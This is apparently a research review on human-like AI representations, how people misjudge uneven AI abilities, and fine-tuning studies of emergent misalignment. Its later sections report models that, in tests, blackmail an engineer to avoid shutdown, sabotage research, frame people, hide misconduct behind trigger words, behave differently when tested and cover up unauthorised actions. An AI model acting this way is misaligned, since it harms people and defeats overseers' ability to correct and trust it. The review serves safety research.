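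Psychologists had already collected millions of odd-one-out judgements, but on only a few thousand pictures. Large networks fine-tuned directly on so few pictures would memorise them and forget other skills. The team therefore kept a strong existing network fixed and used the judgements to train a small adapter on top of it. The adapted network then produced millions of artificial judgements about a much larger and more varied collection of pictures, and the team fine-tuned other networks to match these judgements.

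The students learn which pair is most similar and how clear that choice is. Suppose the teacher gives the fox and the cat a similarity score of 2 and the other two pairs a score of 0. A standard formula raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives the fox and the cat a 79 per cent chance of being the most similar pair. A student that scores the fox and the starfish at 1 and the other pairs at 0 gives the fox and the cat only 21 per cent. Training moves the student's percentages towards the teacher's and penalises moving the student's parameters far from their original values.

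On new questions about broad categories, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 36 to 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33 per cent. After the training they agreed 66 to 69 per cent of the time, more often than a single person did (62 per cent). Their uncertainty also became more human-like. Before the training, it was almost unrelated to how long people took to decide on these questions, and afterwards the correlation was about 0.5.

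The students also improved at tasks unrelated to imitating people. The team gave four networks a single labelled example of each category in ten collections of pictures. Accuracy rose in 32 of the 40 cases, and one network became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pet breeds. All the networks did better on photographs chosen because they fool networks, by up to 9.5 percentage points. They also did better when a category contained different kinds of things in testing than in training.

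This is strong evidence that better-organised concepts can make a vision system more reliable, because the researchers changed the representations and then measured the effect. The eight cases without a gain show that human similarities don't suit every task. It is also unclear whether the students' remaining mistakes are human-like. Caglar and colleagues list networks trained on human similarity judgements among the systems to test next.

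### Learning what people consider wrong

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, applied the same idea to moral lessons. An assistant that learns from feedback has to generalise from each correction. If its owner penalises it for stealing sweets, it should avoid other thefts without trying them first.

Suppose people rate how acceptable actions are, giving "steal sweets" 10 out of 100 and "lend a bicycle" 90, and a program has to predict their rating for "steal a bicycle". One simple method averages the known ratings, weighted by each action's similarity to the new one. If the program's similarities are like a person's, "steal sweets" might get a weight of 0.9 and "lend a bicycle" 0.1, for a prediction of 18. A program that relies more on the word "bicycle" might use weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and would wrongly predict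 that stealing a bicycle is fairly acceptable, with a rating of 74.

Wynn and colleagues wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action and judged how similar the actions were. A simple learning program, which took its measure of how similar the actions were from one of a range of language models, then chose among the actions for 1,000 rounds and received a reward based on people's ratings. In a second stage, it chose among 25 actions it had never tried, without further feedback.

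The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the better the program chose among the new actions. For morality, the closeness of the match had a correlation of 0.63 with the average reward and −0.69 with the number of bad choices. The researchers repeated the experiment for nine other qualities, including honesty, fairness and loyalty, and found similar results for all except the difficulty of an action, which probably varies more from person to person.

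The evidence that human-like representations make learning itself safer is less consistent. While the program was still receiving feedback, representations more similar to people's were associated with fewer bad choices for six of the ten qualities, but slightly more for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. The paper's summary claims safer exploration in general, but the results only partly support this.

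A comparison with deliberately useless similarities gave a clearer result. The program made about 594 immoral choices in 1,000 rounds when it treated actions as similar if their descriptions had the same number of letters, and 38 when it used people's similarity judgments. But few developers would consider using representations that bad, and the differences between real language models matter more in practice.

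The effect nearly disappeared when language models chose the actions themselves. Across nine chatbots, the correlations were 0.10 with reward and −0.16 with immoral choices. Most of the chatbots averaged less than one immoral choice, which left little room for improvement. Their developers had already trained them extensively on what people approve of, so 50 short descriptions of plainly good or bad acts were an easy test.

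### Whether human-like concepts make systems safer

AligNet supports the claim for one type of danger, where a system harms someone because it misperceives the world. A self-driving car that groups a pedestrian in fancy dress with other people, rather than with shop displays of the same colour, is less likely to hit them. The values study supports a narrower claim, that a system with human-like similarities can extend a moral lesson to new cases from less feedback. Neither experiment tested what a capable system does when it understands that people would object to an action but would gain from it. Having human concepts doesn't rule out harm in that case, since con artists have them and use them to deceive people.

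Making AI systems more human-like could also make their mistakes harder to catch. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that AligNet made the representations of different networks more similar to one another as well as to people's. If their mistakes became more similar too, developers would lose some of the benefit of using one network to check another, though nobody seems to have measured this. The same applies when one of the checkers is a person. A hospital that adds an AI system to read scans alongside a radiologist gains most if the system detects tumours that the radiologist would miss. A system that makes the same mistakes as the radiologist is a poor choice for that job, even if its failures are easy to understand.

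## What people expect AI to get right

Most people who decide where to use an AI system try it on a few tasks and guess from the results what else it can do, without comparing its mistakes with human ones. Researchers have studied these guesses by asking people to predict an AI's answers and then checking the predictions.

### Why one skill is evidence of another

People often make the same kind of guess about each other, and it usually works. Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add fractions, because schools teach fractions first and calculus builds on them. Abilities also tend to go together. Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Employers rely on this, according to Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. They ask candidates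 about specialist skills and assume that any adult can perceive, reason and communicate well enough to work.

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes this reasoning as an "ability model", in which the chance of success rises with a person's ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Suppose a strong student correctly answers 99 per cent of easy questions and 60 per cent of hard ones, a weak student correctly answers 80 per cent and 10 per cent, and the student we meet is equally likely to be either. One mistake on an easy question lowers the chance that we have met the strong student from 50 per cent to 5, while a mistake on a hard question lowers it only to 31. A correct answer to a hard question raises it to 86 per cent, and a correct answer to an easy one raises it only to 55.

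These inferences fail if the learner finds different things difficult than people do. A language model learns whatever helps it predict its training text, rather than studying fractions before calculus. A task that is easy for people but rare in that text may therefore give it more trouble than one that is hard but common.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to the 2023 version of ChatGPT. It got 82 per cent right, compared with 67 per cent for adults recruited online, and it did about as well on the problems people found hard as on those they found easy. But people asked to predict its answers expected it to struggle with the same problems people do. When the human failure rate on a problem was 10 percentage points higher, their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success was about 3 points lower. For those predicting a person's answers, the estimate was 6.5 points lower.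 A current model would probably get nearly all these problems right, but the experiment was about people's predictions.

### The human generalization function

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these predictions across many more topics. It defined the human generalization function as a person's belief, after seeing a model's answer to one question, that the model will answer another correctly. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would get a question right, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, moral philosophy and arithmetic.

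For most random pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about whether it would get the other right. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, doesn't affect what people expect of a model's arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change people's beliefs, and concentrated the survey on those. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, BERT correctly identified which had changed them 81 per cent of the time, so people's guesses follow a pattern. BERT also predicted that wrong answers would change beliefs in 46 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for right answers.

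These guesses can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user who recognises A's limits asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. After seeing B solve advanced problems, the same user assumes it can do all of mathematics, asks it 100 questions on each of the three subjects, and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with A.

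Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. For each question they calculated

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, b is the person's belief that it will, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. A user should rely on the model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50 per cent when α is 1 and 99 per cent when α is 99. The researchers divided each model's average score by the highest it could have reached. GPT-4 came first at the 50 per cent threshold, with 0.569, but last at 99 per cent, with 0.379. Alpaca, a far smaller model, came first at 99 per cent, with 0.392.

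GPT-4's fall to last place at the 99 per cent threshold doesn't mean that it would do the most harm. At that threshold, nearly all the weight falls on wrong answers, and dividing by the highest possible score removes the credit for making fewer of them. GPT-4 came last because people would be slightly more confident about the questions it got wrong. The eight scores were also very close and came from only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so their order may be partly chance. The study provides much stronger evidence that people generalise in predictable ways, and that this can mislead them, than it does for this ranking. People who saw a Llama model correctly answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy became more confident that it could recognise a plainly immoral act, which it then failed to do.

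### Jaggedness

AI researchers call a profile like model B's jagged, meaning that the system is highly capable at some tasks but fails at others that people find no harder. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems "may excel at some difficult tasks while failing at other, simpler ones". As of February 2026, systems that had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions still had trouble counting the objects in a picture and recovering from basic errors in long tasks, though such examples become outdated quickly.

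People's abilities are uneven across tasks too, but in ways that other people are used to. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures jaggedness against human performance. For each task, the paper subtracts the average human score from the model's score, divides the result by the standard deviation of people's scores, and caps it at 3 in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these capped results across tasks.

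Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below it on the original ARC puzzles, which gives an index of 1.5. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 above average, so its index fell to 0.91. Morris and colleagues used only these two tasks to illustrate the method, and the index depends heavily on which tasks testers choose. A model that reached the cap on every chosen task would have an index of 0, even if it did badly on everything else.

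The index also can't show whether users know where the weak spots are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if people can't find out where it is reliable. In a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, GPT-4 improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on another that seemed similar.

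### Whether experience helps

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), participants with more experience of AI predicted its choices no more accurately than the others did, though they may also have differed in other ways. The 300 participants, all Americans, made economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to expect the model to choose as they had.

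He et al. also show how a better AI can leave such users worse off. Suppose someone's usual choice is 10 points away from the best one, and they underestimate an AI's errors by half. If the AI's choice is 21 points off, they think it is 10.5 points off and keep their own. If developers then improve the AI so that its choice is 19 points off, the user thinks it is 9.5 points off, relies on it, and ends up 19 points from the best choice instead of 10.

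Feedback helps more than general experience. In another experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, 117 people assigned 60 mathematics problems to either a person or ChatGPT, and learned after each one whether the answer was right. The researchers had selected easy problems on which people did better (78 per cent to 66) and hard ones on which ChatGPT did better (66 to 23), so the best policy was to assign the easy ones to people and the hard ones to ChatGPT. By the end, 73 per cent of participants who were shown the AI as a "black box" chose this policy, compared with 55 per cent of those who were shown an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers.

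AI's human-like presentation probably encouraged people to expect human-like abilities. The tendency to attribute human qualities to other things is called anthropomorphism, and fluent language strengthens it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the impression of a mind behind a chatbot's words to seeing a face in the clouds. It warns that knowing the chatbot is a computer program may not be enough to dispel that impression.

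Without feedback, people may not notice that an assistant is always wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss a series of difficult reasoning questions with a chatbot. The table shows how often the chatbot persuaded them.

| Chatbot's earlier advice | Persuaded, with feedback (%) | Persuaded, without feedback (%) |
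|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67 | 38 |
| Always wrong | 21 | 48 |

The difference between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically reliable, so people without feedback apparently learned nothing about the chatbot's accuracy. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found hard to judge, and users would notice more mistakes on familiar topics. But the mistakes of a jagged system that is usually right should be harder to notice than those of one that is always wrong, and people who ask for medical or legal advice may not find out for months whether it was good.

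With practice, users can learn to predict some kinds of AI error. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that people who knew the source language fairly well got better at predicting a translation system's mistakes, while those with only basic knowledge struggled. Showing users a transcript of the speech helped, but highlighting likely errors made them rely on the system too much. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), people predicted a chatbot's behaviour better when they saw a display of its internal activity, but not when they only read its replies.

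### Making failures easier to anticipate

Another approach is to change the AI so that it fails where people expect. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and colleagues attribute jaggedness to mental functions that shape what people do but are barely reflected in what they write. One example is metacognition, or self-monitoring, which the researchers think helps people recover from mistakes in long tasks.

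Mineault and colleagues asked leading models from late 2025 to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models wrote competent code for a board with movable pieces, but the positions they set up were most often impossible. A novice programmer might struggle to code the board but would check that the puzzles worked. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, kept using the same failing approach after repeated feedback, although it could have checked the positions with a chess library that its program had already loaded.

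Companies seldom test for this weakness. Mineault and colleagues examined 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had reported when they released new models, and found few that required functions such as self-reflection or flexible changes of strategy. They propose new tests of these functions, along with training data that captures how people think as they work: recordings of eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud, and estimates from mathematical models of human decisions. They suggest about 500 hours of combined brain and behavioural data as a first milestone.

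They argue that systems trained this way would fail in ways that people could "understand, anticipate, and correct". This is plausible, since training on human similarity judgements has already made vision networks more reliable. But nobody has tried such training on this scale for self-monitoring, and a more human-like system might also share its supervisors' blind spots.

Failures can also be predictable without being human-like. Prunty and colleagues give the example of a high jumper. If we know that an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict the result at any height, whereas a record of clearing 85 per cent of attempts is little help unless we know how high the bar was. They rate how much each test question demands of 18 capabilities, such as working memory, on a scale from 0 to 5, and estimate the level of demand at which an AI system begins to fail. They also asked 410 employees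 which capabilities mattered most in their work. Comparing these answers with the system's estimated limits can identify jobs worth trying it on, but can't replace the trial, because the employees rated how important each capability was, not how much of it the job required.

### Dismissing real ability

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a system has no real ability because it doesn't work or fail the way a person would. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this mistake "anthropodenial" when people made it about animals.

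Dreyfuss and Raux observed something similar among users of a parenting chatbot. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to fit the seat and advice on baby food are both useless, but the baby food advice seems much stranger. The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents answers that other parents had rated equally useless. Among those who saw the stranger answers, 39 per cent asked for a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49 per cent of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Confusing car seats with baby food would be a good reason to distrust a human adviser, but most of this chatbot's answers were very useful.

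Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue on theoretical grounds that a language model completes patterns without forming beliefs or a model of the world, because its output is a random walk from token to token. The description of the output is accurate, but it doesn't support the conclusion. It leaves out how the system arrives at the probabilities, and a calculator that printed its answer one digit at a time would also fit it, with a probability of 1 for each correct digit. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is hard to explain unless it worked out how the games behaved. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' warning that fluent answers discourage people from checking is better founded, as the results of Jones and colleagues suggest.

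*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends separating competence, what a system is able to do, from performance, what it does on a particular test. A model may fail a test because it can't give its answer in the required format, or because, unlike the human participants, it got no practice. For safety testers, wrongly concluding that the model lacks the ability is as serious an error as overconfidence, since they are unlikely to look for a dangerous ability that they have already ruled out.

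### What exams can show about AI

An examiner who passes a medical student or a learner driver assumes that the candidate can also do much that the exam didn't cover. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) objects that test designers have checked such assumptions only on people. To compare two groups, a test needs measurement invariance, which means that members of either group with the same level of a trait are equally likely to give each answer. Researchers have to show that this holds between people and AI before they can interpret an AI's score as they would a person's.

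Scores on personality questionnaires can easily mislead. Suppose a program answers 4 out of 5 to every statement, including both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". If half the statements are scored in reverse, so that a 4 becomes a 2, the program's average is 3. People's averages in one large sample ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program appears to have an ordinary human personality. Sühr and colleagues cite evidence of this pattern in real language models.

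Knowledge tests have a similar weakness. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Mancoridis and colleagues on "Potemkin understanding", in which models pass tests of a concept but can't use it. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. A teacher would seldom need to check whether a student who could explain a rhyme scheme could also follow it.

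Human exams still show whether an AI system can answer that kind of question, and a failure can reveal a real weakness, so advising people to stop using them as a general rule is too strong. But it is a mistake to infer much more from a pass. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes practitioners making the same mistake when they see large gains on benchmarks and expect them to extend to untested tasks.

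Safety testers need to test an AI system on a sample of the work it will do, with the same tools, instructions and length of conversation. If it handles 300 randomly chosen cases without a dangerous error, they can be 95 per cent confident that such errors occur in fewer than 1 per cent of cases of that kind. They can't extend that figure to a different kind of case, as they might if they were testing a person. The sample should also include requests that users make only after earlier successes have persuaded them to trust the system, because they are then likely to give it work it can't do.

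Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even tests that carefully copy real conditions could miss dangerous abilities before release. Testers can reduce this risk by continuing to check samples of the system's work after release.

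## Fine-tuning experiments on how good and bad conduct spreads

Developers who train a model to behave well have to guess how broadly each lesson will generalize, and even experts can guess badly. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before publication of the best-known experiment on this question did not expect its result.

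### A narrow lesson in bad code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. They paired each request with code that contained a security flaw and no comment pointing it out. As they expected, the model then wrote insecure code for more than 80 per cent of new requests.

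The fine-tuned model's answers on other subjects changed too. In reply to harmless questions, it sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended something dangerous. Betley and colleagues use the term "emergent misalignment" for bad conduct that appears across many subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

The researchers measured misalignment with eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did. The researchers chose the questions for this test, so the figure doesn't mean that one in five ordinary conversations would produce misaligned answers.

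Training models on other data helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not develop similar misconduct. A model trained on the same insecure code also did not, if the users in the training data had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. A third model was trained to comply with harmful requests. It complied with them more often than the insecure-code model, which usually refused, but otherwise behaved much better.

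The teaching comparison is the most informative because the code was the same, but the answers implied different things about the assistant. An assistant is being helpful when it gives flawed code to a teacher who wants examples, but it is committing sabotage when it slips that code into a customer's program.

The effect varied widely between models. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers about half the time, while weaker OpenAI models almost never did. But Turner and colleagues produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations instead of code.

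The format of a question also affected how often models misbehaved. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, then trained GPT-4o on the lists with the instruction removed. The lists often included numbers such as 666. The trained model misbehaved most when a question imitated the format of the lists. Similarly, models trained on insecure code misbehaved when asked to answer in Python code, even some that had seemed unaffected. Other models misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger word, so a tester who didn't know the word would have found nothing wrong.

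Betley and colleagues produced the effect in a Qwen model that had only been through pretraining. This ruled out a popular theory that the effect came from the safety training commercial models receive, because a model taught to separate good conduct from bad could more easily switch between them.

### Why the misconduct spreads

The most common explanation is that the model takes on one of the personas it acquired in pretraining. Code with a hidden flaw is what a malicious character might write, so fine-tuning on it would make the model more likely to answer other questions as that character. This explanation fits the teaching comparison well, since a helpful character could have written the same code for a class.

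In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such a character inside OpenAI's models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into recognisable patterns called features, and compared the features before and after fine-tuning. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misconduct most strongly, and the researchers could use it to predict which models would misbehave. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that artificially strengthening several of these made misaligned models behave well again. Because the researchers changed the features and then observed the conduct, this is good evidence that the features help cause it.

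The evidence that a misaligned model is playing a villain is weaker. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026), models trained on insecure code gave ratings close to the top of the scale, very different from those the original models gave when told to play toxic characters. The paper suggests that the training damages a model's ability to represent distinct characters.

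Another explanation is that a general solution is easier to learn than a narrow one, as Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026. A small calculation shows how this could work. Imagine two adjustable numbers that push a model towards harmful answers. The first, *g*, affects every question. The second, *n*, affects only medical questions and has half the effect per unit, so the push is

g + 0.5n on medical questions, and g on all others

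Suppose the training data contains only harmful medical answers, and the model needs a push of 5 to produce them. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises *g* twice as fast as *n* and stops at *g* = 4 and *n* = 2. The model then also gets a push of 4 toward harmful answers on other subjects, although the data contains nothing about them. A purely medical solution exists, with *g* = 0 and *n* = 10, but it requires a much larger change and fits the data no better.

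In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to search for narrower solutions, but found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. A wider search might still find one. The explanation also leaves open why a model should have anything like *g*, a single quantity that affects harm on every subject. One possible reason is that the model has a persona.

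In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the spread is ordinary generalisation, which depends on how similar a new question is to the training data. Before any harmful training, they recorded the model's internal activity for each question as a list of numbers. They measured the distance between each question's list and the average list for the training questions as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. For example, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96 and a distance of 0.04, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0 and a distance of 1.

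Across 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset, fine-tuned models gave worse answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73. Zhang and colleagues also found that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict its conduct afterwards. However, Li and colleagues correlated averages for groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the variation, so predictions for single questions would be less reliable.

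This similarity depended on format as well as subject. When the researchers rewrote the same harmful content as code instead of advice, misconduct was 52.5 per cent lower on average. They also tested a remedy that removes a "misalignment direction" from a model's internal activity. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction found in that same model cut misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3 per cent, so a remedy developed on one model can make another worse.

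Li and colleagues think the persona account is wrong. When they told the original models to be evil, the answers were worse on average than those of the fine-tuned models, but their harmfulness had almost no overall correlation with distance (−0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning). This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, but it doesn't rule out a character that shows more strongly in situations resembling the lesson. The models also differed greatly, and in one of the four the correlation was about the same whether the researchers told the model to be evil or fine-tuned it.

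Similarity can't be the whole explanation. The secure-code model trained on the same 6,000 requests, so the test questions were just as similar to its training data, yet it behaved well. Similarity helps predict where a learned behavior will appear, but the content of the training answers determines whether that behavior is bad. A persona could still be part of what the model learns, and it could spread beyond code because general solutions are easier to learn.

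### Predicting and limiting the spread

Developers can estimate the spread without settling its cause. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice or excessive flattery in one subject, then tested them on others. They fitted the results with

z(other subject) = a + b × z(training subject)

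Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 98 per cent becomes 2. The slope *b* measures how much conduct in the other subject changes with conduct in the training subject.

For each pair of subjects, such as medicine and home repairs, one line relating the spread to how much a model learned of the original lesson fitted all five models well. Standard ways of restraining training, such as penalising large parameters, mostly moved a model along this line, reducing the spread only because the model learned less.

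Changing which part of the network learned was more effective. A network processes text through a series of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues restricted fine-tuning to three of them at a time. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.63 when they fine-tuned the first three layers and 0.37 when they fine-tuned the last three. The table illustrates the difference using these slopes and an invented value of −0.5 for *a*.

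| Unsafe answers on medicine (%) | Unsafe on repairs, first layers trained (%) | Unsafe on repairs, last layers trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31 | 31 |
| 84 | 55 | 45 |
| 98 | 78 | 59 |

Training only the last layers therefore limits the spread without removing it. It didn't limit the spread of flattery, which appeared in other subjects about as often as in the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained.

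The line was also less reliable for a model that was not used to fit it. It typically explained 94 per cent of the variation in flattery but only 67 per cent of that in unsafe advice. A developer could use it to decide how urgently to test a new model, but would still need to run the tests.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a few hundred harmless examples restored good conduct in misaligned models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found an even faster recovery, then traced most of it to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models. A model that recovers quickly in tests may therefore have responded to a superficial feature such as answer length. Dubiński and colleagues warned in 2026 that common remedies can also leave misconduct that appears only in particular contexts.

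### Lessons in good conduct

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how to make good conduct spread. Their tests place a model in a fictional dilemma where it can act on its own and could reach its goal by doing wrong. In one test, the model learns from company emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmail the engineer.

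The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct in the tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Dilemmas like the tests, showing the right action | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 | 3 |
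| More of the same | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

The weak result in the second row is surprising, since every example showed an assistant resisting almost the same temptation as in the tests. Examples that also discussed why the action was right worked much better. Conversations in which the AI gave users advice worked as well as the largest set of test-like dilemmas and used one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma.

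The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit. Training on test-like dilemmas improved test scores without reducing misconduct in the audit, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect. Anthropic had used such dilemmas to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

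Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. Their results support this but don't isolate the effect of reasons. They got answers with better reasoning by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions about honesty, openness and deference to people, which probably changed more than the explanations. For the advice conversations, a model revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, misconduct was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training. The quality of the advice clearly mattered, but the experiment can't show how much of that quality came from the reasons.

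Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test. They trained models on documents that discussed the intended rules of conduct, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had been trained on different documents. For instance, suppose two models are fine-tuned to refuse requests to read a partner's email. One trained on documents about privacy might also refuse requests for someone else's medical records, while one trained on documents about legal liability might also refuse requests for pirated films.

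Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. None of this material dealt with the test situations. Training on a large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers think a model in an unfamiliar situation acts as pretraining taught it to expect an AI to act in such a story, and many AIs in science fiction behave badly. In support of this, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

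More varied training also helped. Most of Claude's earlier safety training was ordinary chats. When the researchers added descriptions of software tools to the training exercises, Claude's conduct in the tests improved faster, even though the tools were no use for the tasks.

These results are encouraging, but Anthropic's later assessment is more cautious. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), wrote in the December *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

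Lindsey summarizes experience and gives no rates to compare with the earlier experiments. The statement is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the most obvious kind of training generalized poorly. They ran most of their experiments on older and smaller Claude models, and Anthropic wrote the constitution, the training data and the tests. Their success shows that good conduct can spread to situations very different from the training examples, but not that developers can count on this for a new model.

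### Whether people learn conduct this way

Parents worry that a child who gets away with small lies will go on to bigger ones, and some evidence supports this. In 2016 Garrett and colleagues had 80 adults advise a partner on how much money was in a jar. When participants could gain by misleading the partner, their lies grew over the session. Activity during the lies also declined in a brain region that responds to emotion, and a larger decline predicted a bigger increase in the next lie. Welsh and colleagues found in 2015 that people were more likely to cheat for a large reward if the temptation had grown gradually than if it appeared suddenly.

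Both studies examined whether dishonesty leads to more dishonesty of the same kind. They don't show that lying about a jar of coins makes people cruel or changes their political views. People sometimes compensate for a bad act. Gneezy and colleagues reported in 2014 that participants who had lied for money were more likely to give to charity afterwards.

People's honesty in one setting is also a weak guide to their honesty in another. In the 1920s Hartshorne and May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at games and at home. The average correlation between different tests was about 0.23, so a child's conduct in one explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in another. Later analysis of the same data found somewhat more consistency, but far less than in models that praised Nazis after being fine-tuned on insecure code.

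There is stronger evidence that explaining a rule helps children obey it than that it helps them apply the lesson to new situations. In a 1969 experiment by Parke, young boys heard a loud buzzer when they reached for attractive toys. Boys who were also given a reason, such as that the toys might break, touched them less when left alone than boys who heard only the buzzer. The test used the same toys as the lesson, so it didn't show whether the boys would apply the lesson elsewhere. Hoffman and Saltzstein found in 1967 that children whose mothers explained how misbehaviour affected others tended to show more guilt and other signs of having adopted moral rules as their own. This is a correlation, and it may arise because parents find it easier to reason with a well-behaved child.

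Lepper tested transfer more directly in 1973. Children who had avoided a forbidden toy after a mild threat cheated less in a different game three weeks later than children who had avoided it after a severe threat. The usual interpretation is that children who obey with little outside pressure conclude that they are people who behave well. This resembles the persona account of models, though the children were given a mild threat rather than an explanation.

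Stories can help children too. In 2014, Lee and colleagues tempted children to peek at a toy, told them a story, and then asked whether they had peeked. "George Washington and the Cherry Tree", in which a boy is praised for confessing, made the children more likely to tell the truth, but *Pinocchio* and *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, in which liars suffer for lying, did not. The children were tested minutes later on the same behavior the story was about, whereas Claude was trained on millions of words of stories unrelated to blackmail.

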